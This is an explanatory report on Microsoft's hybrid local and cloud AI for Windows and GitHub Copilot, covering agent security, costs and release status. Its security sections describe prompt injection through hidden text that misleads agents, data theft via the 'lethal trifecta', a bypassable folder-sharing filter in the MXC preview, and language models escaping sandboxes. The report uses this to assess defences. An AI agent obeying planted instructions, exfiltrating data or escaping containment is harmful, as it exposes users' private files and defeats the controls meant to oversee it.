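Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist these attacks. But even a low success rate is a problem when an attacker can send the same document to many people. If 10,000 agents read it and 1 percent of the attacks succeed, there are 100 victims.

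Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) promises that Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, protects against prompt injection in real time, including on home PCs. The post gives no detection rate. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, it would be useful to know how Defender performs against attackers who have studied it.

Running the model locally doesn't solve this problem, because the hidden text reaches the model wherever it runs. A small local model may be easier to fool than a large cloud model. GitHub limits the danger in HydraFusion by giving the reviewing models no tools, but Copilot needs tools to organize files or fix a PC.

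### The 2025 design: Agent Workspace

Microsoft began by separating the agent from the user. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a standard Windows account for agents and a contained environment called Agent Workspace. Copilot Actions could work there on its own desktop while the user did something else.

The separate account let Windows give the agent fewer rights than the user had. But in the early preview, the agent could reach folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, where many people keep most of their personal files.

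In November 2025, Microsoft added rules requiring developers to sign their agents digitally, so that Windows could recognize and block malicious ones. Agents' requests to registered tools, such as the one for managing files, had to go through a checkpoint in Windows that verified the caller's identity, applied the permissions and logged the request.

### How MXC confines an agent

MXC turns the same idea into a general tool for developers. Microsoft's principle is that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". A developer or administrator therefore writes a policy listing the files and network destinations the agent may use, and stores it where the agent can't change it. MXC translates the policy into operating system controls, which enforce it while the agent runs.

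If an agent reaches a limit, it may be able to explain what is blocking the task, ask the user or an administrator for access, or find a safer way to do the task. This helps when the agent has made an honest mistake, but a misled agent can also ask for more access, so the user still has to judge the request.

MXC offers several kinds of isolation. With process isolation, the default, the agent's commands run within the user's own session but with far fewer rights. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, explains how this works, based on the code of the June preview:

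1. Windows creates a new security identity that starts with almost no access.
2. MXC gives this identity access to the folders in the policy and ties firewall rules to it, so the rules don't affect other programs.
3. Windows creates the process but keeps it paused. It doesn't inherit the parent program's environment variables, where developers often store passwords and access keys.
4. MXC adds any limits on the clipboard, the screen and simulated typing. Only then does the process start, so it never runs without them.

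On PCs without the newer Windows controls, the preview instead temporarily changed the permissions on the user's real files and had to restore them afterwards, even if the program crashed.

Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard, much like Agent Workspace. Microsoft recommends it for long jobs that run alongside the user's work. The agent can't see the user's personal folders unless someone shares them, but sharing a folder also shares everything inside it. Sharing the whole drive would therefore have exposed nearly everything, so Microsoft added a filter to the preview to ignore such requests. Its programmers called the filter an "emergency mitigation" and listed several ways to write a folder's location that it would miss. Microsoft may have fixed this since June.

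A virtual machine offers the strongest separation because the agent runs in a small simulated computer. To reach the user's files without permission, the agent would have to break out of that computer too. Microsoft suggests virtual machines for sensitive data and untrusted code, and notes that language models are getting better at escaping from ordinary sandboxes. According to documentation cited in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on the project, one version starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 MB of memory. But the virtual machine options were still experimental after the October release.

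### One folder and one website

A bakery owner might want an agent to update the shop's website. The pages are in one folder on the PC, and the finished versions go to the company that hosts the site. The policy allows the agent only to read and change that folder and to connect to the hosting company.

CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) gives a stricter sample policy that lets a command read one folder, blocks all network access and stops the command after 30 seconds. The bakery's agent needs more freedom than that, and this creates some risks:

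| What the agent tries to do | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Change the opening hours on a page | Works | The page is in the project folder |
| Open a tax return in Documents | Fails | The file is outside the folder |
| Send the pages to a stranger's server | Fails | The policy doesn't list that server |
| Delete every page in the folder | Works | Permission to change files includes deleting them |
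| Publish a customer list stored in the folder | Works | The policy permits both the file and the destination |

MXC treats the last two actions like any other permitted step. It can't distinguish an action the owner asked for from one the agent took by mistake or because a hidden instruction in a supplier's document misled it.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. The bakery owner could move the customer list to a folder the agent can't reach, so it would have access to little worth stealing. The owner could also have the agent work on a copy of the pages, then review and approve them before publication.

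The agent's account with the hosting company needs its own limits because, as CodeReport Global points out, a sandbox can't control what a signed-in account may change on someone else's server. If the agent signs in as the site's administrator, it may be able to delete the whole site. An account that can only edit pages would be safer.

MXC can also contain the whole agent, not just its commands or tools. If that agent uses a cloud model, the policy must allow connections to both the model and the hosting company.

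Developers should also test whether their system can enforce the policy. In June, Microsoft listed website filtering as not yet supported on Windows. On macOS, the released version still has to send traffic through a separate program to filter it by website.

### Who acted, and who sets the rules

If an agent deletes a folder while using Anna's account, the PC's records may show only that Anna's account deleted it. A separate identity for the agent solves this. With session isolation, Windows gives the agent a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organizations, and records the agent's activity under that identity. With process isolation, the agent works in Anna's own session, so Windows has to tag the agent's processes instead.

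This helps a company find out what happened and withdraw an agent's access. But an identity alone doesn't show whether the agent followed Anna's request, made a mistake or obeyed a hidden instruction. An investigator would also need a record of what the agent read and did.

Companies can set rules through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing work devices. Under the 2025 design, administrators could turn Agent Workspace and the agents' tools on or off for each PC, set a minimum security level and read event logs. With MXC, they will be able to require isolation and restrict which files an agent can access.

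Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for monitoring and managing a company's agents. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that Agent 365 could find agents running on Windows PCs, starting with the open-source agent OpenClaw. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and Anthropic's Claude Code were to follow.

When Microsoft released MXC in October, the Intune rules for it, Entra's help in telling agents from people, and Agent 365's controls for agents on the PC were still due "soon". These tools are mainly for organizations. Most home users have no administrator to set rules or read logs, so they have to rely on Copilot's default settings and their own judgement.

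### Does Copilot run inside MXC?

Microsoft doesn't seem to have confirmed whether the general Copilot assistant runs inside MXC. It doesn't appear in either of the lists that Millward gives:

| Status in October 2026 | Agents and related software |
|---|---|
| Support MXC | GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio, Nvidia's OpenShell, Unsloth |
| Announced | Claude Code, Box, Egnyte, Heidi Health, Hermes Agent, Manus, Perplexity, Raycast, Simular |

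Both lists need some caution. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports a search for confirmation that Codex uses MXC, which found none in the project's code or documentation. But Microsoft has published demonstrations of Perplexity, Box, Egnyte and Simular working with MXC, so some of the announced products may be nearly ready.

We can't infer anything about Copilot from GitHub Copilot's place on the first list. Microsoft may still add Copilot to MXC before the new features arrive, or keep it in something like Agent Workspace.

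MXC would also be harder to use for Copilot than for a coding agent. A coding agent can often do its job in one folder, but someone who asks Copilot to tidy their files may want it to reach all of them. A policy that permits this offers little protection if Copilot makes a mistake.

Repairs are harder still. Holmwood found that MXC can stop a program from changing display and system settings, which a troubleshooting assistant may need to change. Microsoft could keep Copilot in a strict container and let it request repairs from a separate tool that offers only a short list of safe ones. In November 2025, Microsoft previewed a similar tool that lets agents adjust Windows settings.

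### Is Windows "the most secure platform for agents"?

Microsoft calls Windows "the most secure platform for agents" in its October post, and Millward quotes Davuluri making the same claim at the event. Microsoft bases the claim on containment, identity and manageability. Of these, only containment, called MXC, became generally available that day.

Microsoft made much weaker claims about MXC in June, when it warned people not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary and admitted that some of the policies its software generated were too permissive. It removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the release.

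Microsoft fixed some problems in between. For example, developers couldn't block particular folders on Windows in June, but they could by October. The developer behind the notes still recommends relying on MXC to guard against accidents, but not to stop a determined attacker.

Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were divided over the sandbox. One programmer argued that a shared tool is better than having every developer build their own, which is hard to do well. Another read the documentation and had almost no confidence in the code. A third claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked.

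None of these assessments tested the released version against real attacks. Holmwood's is the most detailed, but it covers the preview version and examines how the isolation works without testing whether it withstands attacks.

Other companies also confine their agents. Holmwood notes that Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran the entire agent in a virtual machine, with a list of permitted network destinations. This isolates the agent more strongly than MXC does by default. Microsoft's claim is stronger if it covers only what the operating system itself provides, since Holmwood knew of no other operating system maker with a comparable built-in tool.

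MXC also works on macOS and Linux, so it isn't an advantage unique to Windows, although it enforces less on macOS. Supporting the broader claim would require running the same agents on all three systems and attacking them in the same ways.

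## Does moving work onto the PC save money, and for whom?

Microsoft argues that local models let customers do more with the same budget, because tokens processed on the PC don't add to the cloud bill. That is true, but the saving depends on what the same tokens would have cost in the cloud, which is now very little for the routine coding that local models handle well.

### How GitHub Copilot charges for models

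GitHub charges separately for the text a model reads, the text it writes and the text it rereads from its cache, according to *How model pricing works*. It converts the total into AI credits worth one cent each. The Indiana Office of Technology, which publishes a price list for state employees, estimates that a typical chat uses 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That chat costs about a sixth of a cent with the cloud version of MAI Code 1.1 Flash, which is priced at $0.20 per million tokens of input and $1.20 per million of output. The same chat costs 2.8 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, which is priced at $4 and $20.

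Every plan includes some credits. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, paid individual plans come with base credits equal in value to the subscription price, plus a "flex allotment" that GitHub can change. Companies pool the credits of all their users. Once the credits run out, customers can pay for more usage at the same rates.

Copilot Fusion has no price of its own. GitHub bills each model it uses at that model's standard rate. For a limited time, customers on paid plans get 30 percent off these model costs.

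### Is the local model free to use?

It appears to be. GitHub's price list has no entry for the on-device model, and Vijayan describes local coding as "without per-token cloud charges".

Moving work to the PC won't make some parts of GitHub Copilot cheaper. Inline code completions are already unlimited on paid plans, so running them locally would save subscribers nothing. Automated code reviews run in the cloud, and GitHub estimates that they cost an average of $1.50 each at the middle effort level, plus a charge for server time. A customer who hasn't used up the month's credits saves no money by working locally, although the credits last longer.

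Switching from the PC to the cloud mid-task also costs money. If Opus 5.5 takes over a 40,000-token conversation, reading it costs about 20 cents, compared with less than one cent if the text were already in its cache.

### What one coding task costs in the cloud

A modest coding task can illustrate what a PC might save. The agent reads 60,000 tokens of new text and writes 10,000. It also rereads 1.2 million tokens from the cache, because each step resends the conversation. The token counts are invented, but the prices are GitHub's from late November.

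With Opus 5.5, storing the new text in the cache costs 30 cents, rereading costs 24 cents and output costs 20 cents, for a total of 74 cents. The cloud version of MAI Code 1.1 Flash does the same amount of reading and writing for 4.8 cents.

A programmer who gives this task to Opus 5.5 could therefore save 69 cents by switching to Microsoft's small model in the cloud. Moving the task from the cloud to the PC saves less than 5 cents more. Most of the saving comes from using a smaller model, which doesn't require a new computer.

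### How long the PC takes to pay for itself

The Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,599, but that version has too little memory for the large coding model. Millward reports that the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box has the recommended 128 GB and starts at $5,999. A buyer who would otherwise have spent $1,500 on an ordinary PC pays about $4,500 more.

The time it takes to recover that money is:

months to break even = extra cost of the PC ÷ (monthly cloud bill × share moved to the PC − added monthly costs)

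The figures in the table are based on 400 of the example tasks a month, or 20 per working day. For now, the only added cost is electricity, about $1.20 a month if the PC runs all the tasks.

| Cloud model the PC replaces | Cloud cost per task | 25% of tasks on the PC | 50% on the PC | All on the PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.74 | 5.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.37 | 10 years | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
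| MAI Code 1.1 Flash, cloud version | $0.048 | 83 years | 42 years | 21 years |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.025 | 175 years | 87 years | 44 years |

The top row makes the PC look attractive because it compares a small model with a much stronger one. Its figure in the right-hand column holds only if the small model can replace Opus 5.5 on every task, which isn't realistic. The third row is the fairest comparison because the model is nearly the same in both places. In that case, the PC will be obsolete long before it has paid for itself. Running all 400 tasks in the cloud would cost $19.20 a month. Since September, a Copilot Business subscription has included $19 of usage per user, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026), so the company might pay only 20 cents extra.

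The break-even time also depends on the price of the PC. If half the tasks move from Opus 5.5 to the PC, each additional $1,000 adds about seven months. The Dev Box is a desktop, so a programmer who still needs a laptop should count the Dev Box's full price, which raises the break-even time from 2.5 to 3.4 years. Someone who would buy a 128 GB machine anyway, for example to edit video, has no extra cost to recover.

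Temporary discounts matter too. With 30 percent off the cloud prices, as Fusion customers get now, the same 2.5 years become 3.6.

### Electricity, failed attempts and waiting

Electricity is a small part of the cost. At the speeds Microsoft has measured, the PC would need to run the model for about four and a half minutes per task, or about 30 hours a month for all 400 tasks. If the PC draws 200 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to the $1.20 a month shown in the table.

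A programmer's time is far more expensive. At $60 an hour, one extra minute of waiting costs $1, which is more than the whole task costs with Opus 5.5. The wait doesn't matter if the programmer works on something else meanwhile, but many people who delegate a small fix will wait for it.

The local model's failures can cancel most of the savings. Suppose that half the tasks move from Opus 5.5 to the PC, which saves $147 a month after electricity. If the local model fails on ten tasks a month that Opus would have solved, and each failure wastes ten minutes and requires a second attempt in the cloud, the customer loses about $107. The remaining saving is $40 a month, so the PC takes more than nine years to pay for itself. If the tasks had come from Sonnet 5.5 instead, the customer would lose money every month.

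Setup time also counts against any savings. In *Local AI in GitHub Copilot*, El Bruno (2026) tried the model on a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of memory and four older Nvidia graphics cards. The model still ran out of memory because each card had only 16 GB of its own, and it worked only after he reduced the context size. This problem is less likely on a new RTX Spark PC.

### The case for a PC that works around the clock

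The financial argument for local models is strongest for agents that run continuously, because a cloud bill grows with every task, while the price of a PC doesn't change with use.

At four and a half minutes per task, one PC could complete about 9,500 of the example tasks in a month. Those tasks would cost $454 with the cloud version of MAI Code 1.1 Flash, compared with about $29 for electricity on the PC. A Dev Box bought only for this purpose would pay for itself in 14 months, even compared with that very cheap cloud model, and possibly sooner if it handled several requests at once.

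But this requires more than 300 useful tasks every day. A software company might have that many if agents write tests for every change, check old code for faults and update documentation overnight. One programmer probably doesn't, and running tasks nobody needs doesn't save money.

### Falling cloud prices

How much a PC bought today saves depends on cloud prices over the next few years, and cloud prices have been falling quickly. MAI Code 1.1 Flash, which GitHub (2026) added in August, had a list price 73 percent lower than its predecessor's. Anthropic's prices have fallen even more. The example task would cost 24.5 cents with Claude Haiku 4.5, which the local model roughly matches at coding, and 2.45 cents with Haiku 5.5.

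Stronger models are getting cheaper as well. Microsoft claims that MAI Code 2 provides 96 percent of Opus 5.5's performance at 5 percent of the cost. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) treats that figure with some suspicion, but if it is roughly right, Microsoft's own cloud models weaken the financial case for its PCs. Routing in the cloud also weakens that case. GitHub reported in November that Fusion Max cost 57 percent less than Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of terminal tasks, and customers don't need a special PC to use it.

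Local models will improve too, and the owner of a 128 GB machine can download better ones at no extra charge. The PC could then take over harder tasks, which save more money when moved off the cloud. But the savings won't grow much if the cloud price of those tasks falls just as fast.

### Does hybrid AI cut costs by a factor of five to ten?

Signal65 gives a much more optimistic figure in a report that Microsoft commissioned. It states that companies can cut the cost of running models by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 if they match each model to the difficulty of the work. The figure comes from CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending, and "related industry research".

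The reported reduction is relative to sending everything to a frontier cloud model, which few careful customers do. It also includes savings from caching and batching (processing many requests together). Cloud services offer both, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from the PC. A chart in the report shows hybrid costs levelling off while cloud costs keep rising, but Signal65 labels the chart illustrative and plans to replace it with measurements.

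Signal65 is more convincing about why companies are worried. It cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on model access rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, even though the price per token fell. Signal65 attributes the increase mainly to agents.

### Research on dividing work between small and large models

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) paired a small local model with a large cloud model to answer questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. Only the local model could read each document in full.

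In the first setup, the cloud model asked questions, the local model looked for answers in the document, and the cloud model wrote the final response. This cut cloud costs by a factor of 30, but the pair achieved only 87 percent of the performance of the cloud model working alone. The small local model had trouble with multi-step instructions and very long texts.

The researchers then changed the protocol to suit the small model:

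1. The cloud model breaks the question into simple jobs, such as finding a company's revenue for one year, without reading the document.
2. The local model carries out these jobs on short sections of the document, many of them in parallel.
3. The PC discards the sections in which the local model found nothing useful and sends the remaining results to the cloud.
4. The cloud model combines them into an answer or orders another round of jobs.

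This version achieved 97.9 percent of the cloud model's performance at 5.7 times lower cloud cost. More supervision by the cloud model improved the answers but reduced the savings. These figures count only spending on cloud tokens, so a buyer would still have to calculate whether the savings cover the price of the local computer.

Microsoft showed a similar feature, called "fleet", at its Build conference in June. According to Signal65, a cloud model plans the work and delegates suitable parts to local models.

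The questions in *Minions* resemble one part of a coding agent's work, which is searching a lot of text for a few relevant lines. A local model could do that part cheaply. But the questions didn't require the models to edit files or run commands, where an early mistake can spoil later steps. An agent that gets each of 20 dependent steps right 98 percent of the time completes only about two thirds of its tasks without an error. Tests can catch some of these errors, so real agents may do better.

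In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran one million real chat and reasoning questions through more than 20 local models on eight kinds of chip to find out how many everyday requests need a large model. The local models could answer 88.7 percent of the questions correctly, though the share varied by subject.

The title refers to their measure of efficiency:

intelligence per watt = share of correct answers ÷ power used in watts

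By this measure, local AI improved 5.3 times between 2023 and 2025, partly through better models and partly through better chips. But data-centre chips were still at least 1.4 times as efficient as local ones when both ran the same model. Moving a model from the cloud to a PC may therefore increase the total energy it uses, and the customer pays for the electricity.

The researchers calculated that a perfect router, which sends each question to the smallest model that can answer it, would cut energy use by about 80 percent compared with sending every question to the largest cloud model. A router that chose the right model 80 percent of the time would still save about 64 percent.

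These results are encouraging for simple requests to the general Copilot assistant, such as explaining a setting or rewriting a paragraph. They are weaker evidence about agents, because the tests used standalone questions and gave the models no tools or files. GitHub's cloud router saved far less in live use than on a benchmark, which is another reason not to apply such percentages directly to a customer's bill.

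### What Microsoft gains

Microsoft benefits when customers run models on their own PCs. It sells some of the hardware, and PC makers pay it for Windows on the rest. Local work also frees capacity in its data centres, which seem to have been short of it. Out of Office Hours describes trying to pay for GitHub Copilot after a free subscription ended, being unable to because of "capacity issues", and switching to Claude. In late August, GitHub announced in a single post that it would reopen sign-ups for its Business and Enterprise plans and change its billing (GitHub, 2026).

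Subscriptions give Microsoft another reason to favor local models. The base credits on an individual plan are worth as much as the subscription costs, so a customer who spends them all on expensive models leaves GitHub little or no profit. If the same customer does half the work on a PC and leaves some credits unspent, GitHub still collects the full subscription price.

This incentive is weaker once customers have used up their credits, because they then pay for every further token, and GitHub loses a sale with each one they move to the PC. The loss is probably small when the model belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI, because GitHub has to pay them to use it. It may be larger for Microsoft's own models.

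Until 23 November, Microsoft offered Surface Laptop Ultra buyers up to $1,000 for an old MacBook Pro, which would have helped those who had one break even noticeably sooner. Hunt (2026), in *Is the Surface Laptop Ultra too expensive?*, found that Windows enthusiasts reacted mostly well to the prices. Wilson reported in *Top‑spec Surface Laptop Ultra goes out of stock during pre‑orders* that the most expensive version soon went out of stock in Microsoft's US store, which could be due to high demand or a small supply.

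### Are predictable costs worth paying for?

A customer may reasonably prefer a fixed cost to a lower but uncertain one. The price of a PC is known in advance, while an agent stuck in a loop overnight can run up an unexpected cloud bill. Cloud terms can also get worse. A Business subscription included $30 of usage until the end of August and $19 after that, and the rates for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on GitHub's price list doubled on 1 December, when a promotion ended.

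GitHub already offers a cheaper way to avoid unexpected charges. Customers can set their budget for extra usage to $0, so that GitHub Copilot stops when the included credits run out. But work stops too, possibly in the middle of the month. With a local model, programmers can continue with simpler tasks at no further charge. For a company that strictly limits its spending, this may be a better reason to buy the PCs than the average saving per task.

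But a hybrid system can't make the whole bill predictable. When Auto chooses the model, the customer doesn't control how much work goes to the cloud, so its finance department can't easily forecast the savings unless programmers select the local model by hand.

People who use Copilot, the general assistant, at home don't normally pay by the token, so when it answers a question on the PC, Microsoft gets the direct saving. The user may get a faster or more private answer, but has paid for the hardware. Not everyone will want to pay for that hardware. Bowden (2026) reported in *Microsoft quietly launches 8GB RAM models of the Surface Pro* that in June Microsoft responded to high prices with cheaper Surface PCs, starting at $849. These PCs have half the memory that a Copilot+ PC requires.

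## What has been released, and to whom?

Two months after the San Francisco event, Microsoft has released much more of its plan to programmers than to people who use Copilot, its general assistant. GitHub's routing system, MXC and the first Nvidia laptops are generally available. Microsoft has yet to release most of Copilot's promised new access to files and recent activity, although it has begun testing a related feature called Copilot Code.

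This table gives the position on 6 December 2026. "Unconfirmed" means that there is no clear evidence either way.

| Component | What Microsoft or GitHub promised | What had arrived | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Fusion, formerly HydraFusion | A research preview, then wider access | General release on 28 October | All GitHub Copilot plans |
| Local routing in GitHub Copilot | Experimental preview by the end of October | Described in VS Code's documentation; release date unclear | Signed-in users, starting with RTX Spark PCs |
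| MXC | Preview in June, then general release | General release on 7 October | Developers on Windows 11, macOS and Linux |
| Intune policies for MXC | "Soon" | Unconfirmed | Companies that manage PCs with Intune |
| RTX Spark laptops | 16 October | On sale | Anyone, from $2,599 for the Surface model |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | November | Unconfirmed | Anyone, from $5,999 |
| DGX Station machines | Later in 2026 | Unconfirmed | Not yet clear |
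| New Windows Search | Gradual release | Preview since October | Windows Insiders in the Experimental channel |
| Link between Copilot and Search | Later in 2026, off by default | Unconfirmed | Selected markets |
| Copilot's use of recent activity, new actions and local models | "In the coming months" | No confirmed release | Copilot+ PCs |
| Copilot Code | Announced in September | Preview on 4 December | Windows Insiders in the US and Canada with Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro |

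Windows Insiders are volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows and its apps. The Experimental channel gives them some of the earliest versions.

### From a command-line preview to every plan

When GitHub introduced HydraFusion on 4 September, only users of the command-line tool could try it. These early users most often asked to have it in more places, and on 30 September GitHub added VS Code and the desktop app. The preview was open to Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise subscribers. On the Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator first had to allow preview features.

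Less than eight weeks after the first preview, GitHub released Copilot Fusion on all its plans and added support for JetBrains' code editors. On 17 November, GitHub added Copilot Fusion to its website, Visual Studio and test versions of its phone apps.

### Did local routing arrive on time?

Nikoletich and Schaefer promised local routing by the end of October, first on RTX Spark PCs. The VS Code documentation describes the feature, so it seems to exist, but it isn't clear when Microsoft released it or whether everyone with a suitable PC has it.

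GitHub normally announces new features in its changelog, a running list of release notices. The obvious day to announce local routing was 28 October, when GitHub released Fusion and many other features for its Universe conference. The Fusion notice doesn't mention local models. That day GitHub also listed a dozen or so changes to GitHub Copilot in VS Code (GitHub, 2026) and did the same for the desktop app (GitHub, 2026), but neither list has a section on local routing.

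Later notices don't settle the matter. On 16 November, GitHub (2026) published a weekly list that includes new cloud models but no on-device models. oaoage's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's round-up for November, covers browser control, agent sessions and the sandbox but has no section on local models.

This doesn't show that Microsoft missed its deadline, because GitHub could have turned on an experimental feature for some users without announcing it. On 4 November, Vijayan published a demonstration in which GitHub Copilot, using a model running on an RTX Spark PC, searched a project for unused code and obsolete settings, then wrote a plan for cleaning it up. But this was Microsoft's own demonstration, and it doesn't establish that Auto could choose that model on a customer's PC.

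Choosing a local model by hand is better documented. Blogger El Bruno and the blog Out of Office Hours both describe doing it on other powerful computers, so a patient user whose computer has enough memory doesn't strictly need an RTX Spark PC.

The move to Fusion makes it harder to tell who has local routing. The documentation describes local routing as part of Auto, but if preview participants had selected Auto, GitHub automatically moved them to Fusion. GitHub's notice doesn't say whether they would have to switch back to Auto to use the local model, or whether they can still switch back.

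The name "Local harness" in VS Code may also confuse people. It refers to software that runs an agent, not to a local model, and GitHub plans to remove it in February 2027. The on-device model needs the newer Copilot harness, which has been the default for new sessions since late October.

### The laptops are on sale, but the cheapest can't run the coding model

Nvidia announced an October 16 launch for Windows 11 laptops with RTX Spark in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16*. The laptops include Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra and models from Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI, according to 智东西's Chinese news report *首款RTX Spark电脑，开卖！可跑1200亿参数大模型* (2026).

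The $2,599 Surface comes with the Home edition of Windows and too little memory for Microsoft's coding model. Versions with more memory come with Windows 11 Pro. The top version has the 128 GB recommended for the coding model and costs $5,899.99, more than twice the advertised starting price.

The top version is only $99 cheaper than the basic Dev Box, which Microsoft planned to ship in November. Microsoft promised the Dev Box would come with VS Code and GitHub Copilot preinstalled, so buyers should avoid some of the trouble the two bloggers had.

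The October update to VS Code may also make a desktop computer more practical, because programmers can now run an agent on a second machine and leave it running after they disconnect their laptop. A Dev Box could work overnight this way, although GitHub hasn't made clear whether the on-device model is available in such sessions.

The DGX Station machines were due later in 2026, so Microsoft and its partners still had a few weeks left on 6 December.

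### MXC arrived before the tools for managing it

MXC went from preview to general release in about four months. On the day of the general release, GitHub released the sandbox based on MXC for the command-line tool, the desktop app and some VS Code sessions. In VS Code, the sandbox works only with Agent Host, a background program that keeps agents running when the user closes the editor window.

Companies still have no date for the Intune policies that Millward reported as coming "soon". Employers can already require programmers to use the sandbox through GitHub's settings, so the wait matters more for companies that use other agents.

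Some related tools are available. On 17 November, GitHub announced that companies could monitor GitHub Copilot's activity through Agent 365. It also released a preview that lets people sign in to the command-line tool with Entra. Signing in this way identifies the employee but doesn't by itself give the agent a separate identity.

### Copilot Code is in preview in two countries

Copilot Code is part of the general Copilot assistant, not GitHub Copilot. Microsoft announced it in September as part of the rebuilt Copilot app. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) described the app as combining chat, Office programs, coding and Autopilot, an always-on agent that customers pay for by usage.

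Copilot Code is for people who know what they need but can't program it themselves. Microsoft's *Copilot Code* (2026) gives examples from work, such as a tracker that stays up to date or a small tool that replaces an awkward routine.

*Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available in Preview* (Giret, 2026) reports that the Copilot Code preview began on 4 December for Insiders in the US and Canada with a Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro subscription. Estadão's *Microsoft lança prévia do Copilot Code para testadores do Windows* adds that they must sign in with a personal account and that their projects draw on the subscription's AI allowance. Microsoft hasn't given a date for other countries or for a general release.

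Copilot Code can build what the user describes, such as a dashboard of household spending or a website for a neighbourhood event. It can also work from documents, spreadsheets and PDFs on the PC if the user gives it access.

In one non-programming example from Microsoft, Copilot Code sorts the Downloads folder into monthly subfolders. This is very close to the file sorting that Microsoft promised for Copilot in October, so some Insiders can already let Copilot read and reorganize files on their PCs. But it works with what the user gives it, and nothing in Estadão's account suggests that it follows the user's recent activity.

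Copilot Code also gives the clearest example so far of how the assistant asks for permission. It stays in the project's folder by default and needs permission to open other locations, go online, run a command or delete a file.

Estadão's account doesn't mention local models, and the requirements suggest that Copilot Code runs in the cloud. They include a subscription and a recent version of the app, but not a Copilot+ PC or a minimum amount of memory. Microsoft would also have little reason to count work against an AI allowance if the user's own PC did it. Microsoft may add local models later, but the preview isn't evidence that Copilot already splits its work between the PC and the cloud.

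### The rest of Copilot's features

Microsoft still gives no timetable for Copilot's other new features beyond "in the coming months". The troubleshooting feature shown in the November video has not been released, but it isn't late, because Microsoft never set a date for it.

In October, Microsoft began giving Insiders a version of Windows Search that shows results in a single list and handles typing errors and synonyms better. These improvements don't depend on Copilot.

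Since late October, programmers have been able to turn on a setting in VS Code that lets GitHub Copilot click buttons and edit text in other desktop programs on Windows or macOS. A preview from November also lets it use Chrome or Edge, including on websites where the programmer has already signed in.

This adds to the risk of prompt injection, though users approve access to each site and handle sign-ins and other important steps themselves, according to oaoage. Both features are close to what Microsoft has promised for the general assistant, but neither is part of hybrid intelligence.

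### The local coding model may not stay long

GitHub plans to retire MAI Code 1.1 Flash from GitHub Copilot on 18 December, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*. That is ten weeks after Microsoft announced the version for PCs. It isn't clear whether the retirement covers that version or only the one in the cloud.

The cloud version is the more likely target, since GitHub must run servers for it. It also has successors, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, which GitHub (2026) added on 17 November. Companies whose administrators have stopped new models from turning on automatically will have to enable the replacements themselves.

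A downloaded model won't stop working if GitHub shuts down a server, but GitHub could remove it from the menu or stop Auto from choosing it. Owners of a 128 GB laptop would then have to connect another local model, for example through Ollama, and would lose the automatic routing until Microsoft supplied a replacement. Anyone considering such a laptop mainly for this model has reason to wait until GitHub clarifies its plans.

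HydraFusion itself changed even faster, since GitHub merged it into Copilot Fusion only three weeks after the October event.

### What early users have found

Early users have reported more about GitHub Copilot than about Windows. But the two bloggers who tried local models had unusual hardware, so their experience is a poor guide to how well the feature works on a new laptop.

Reviewers have tested the Surface Laptop Ultra more thoroughly, but few are likely to have programmed on it with GitHub Copilot for weeks, which would better test whether local routing saves time or interferes with the work.

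By 6 December, testers had only had access to Copilot Code for two days, too little time to learn how often it damages a project or misplaces a file.
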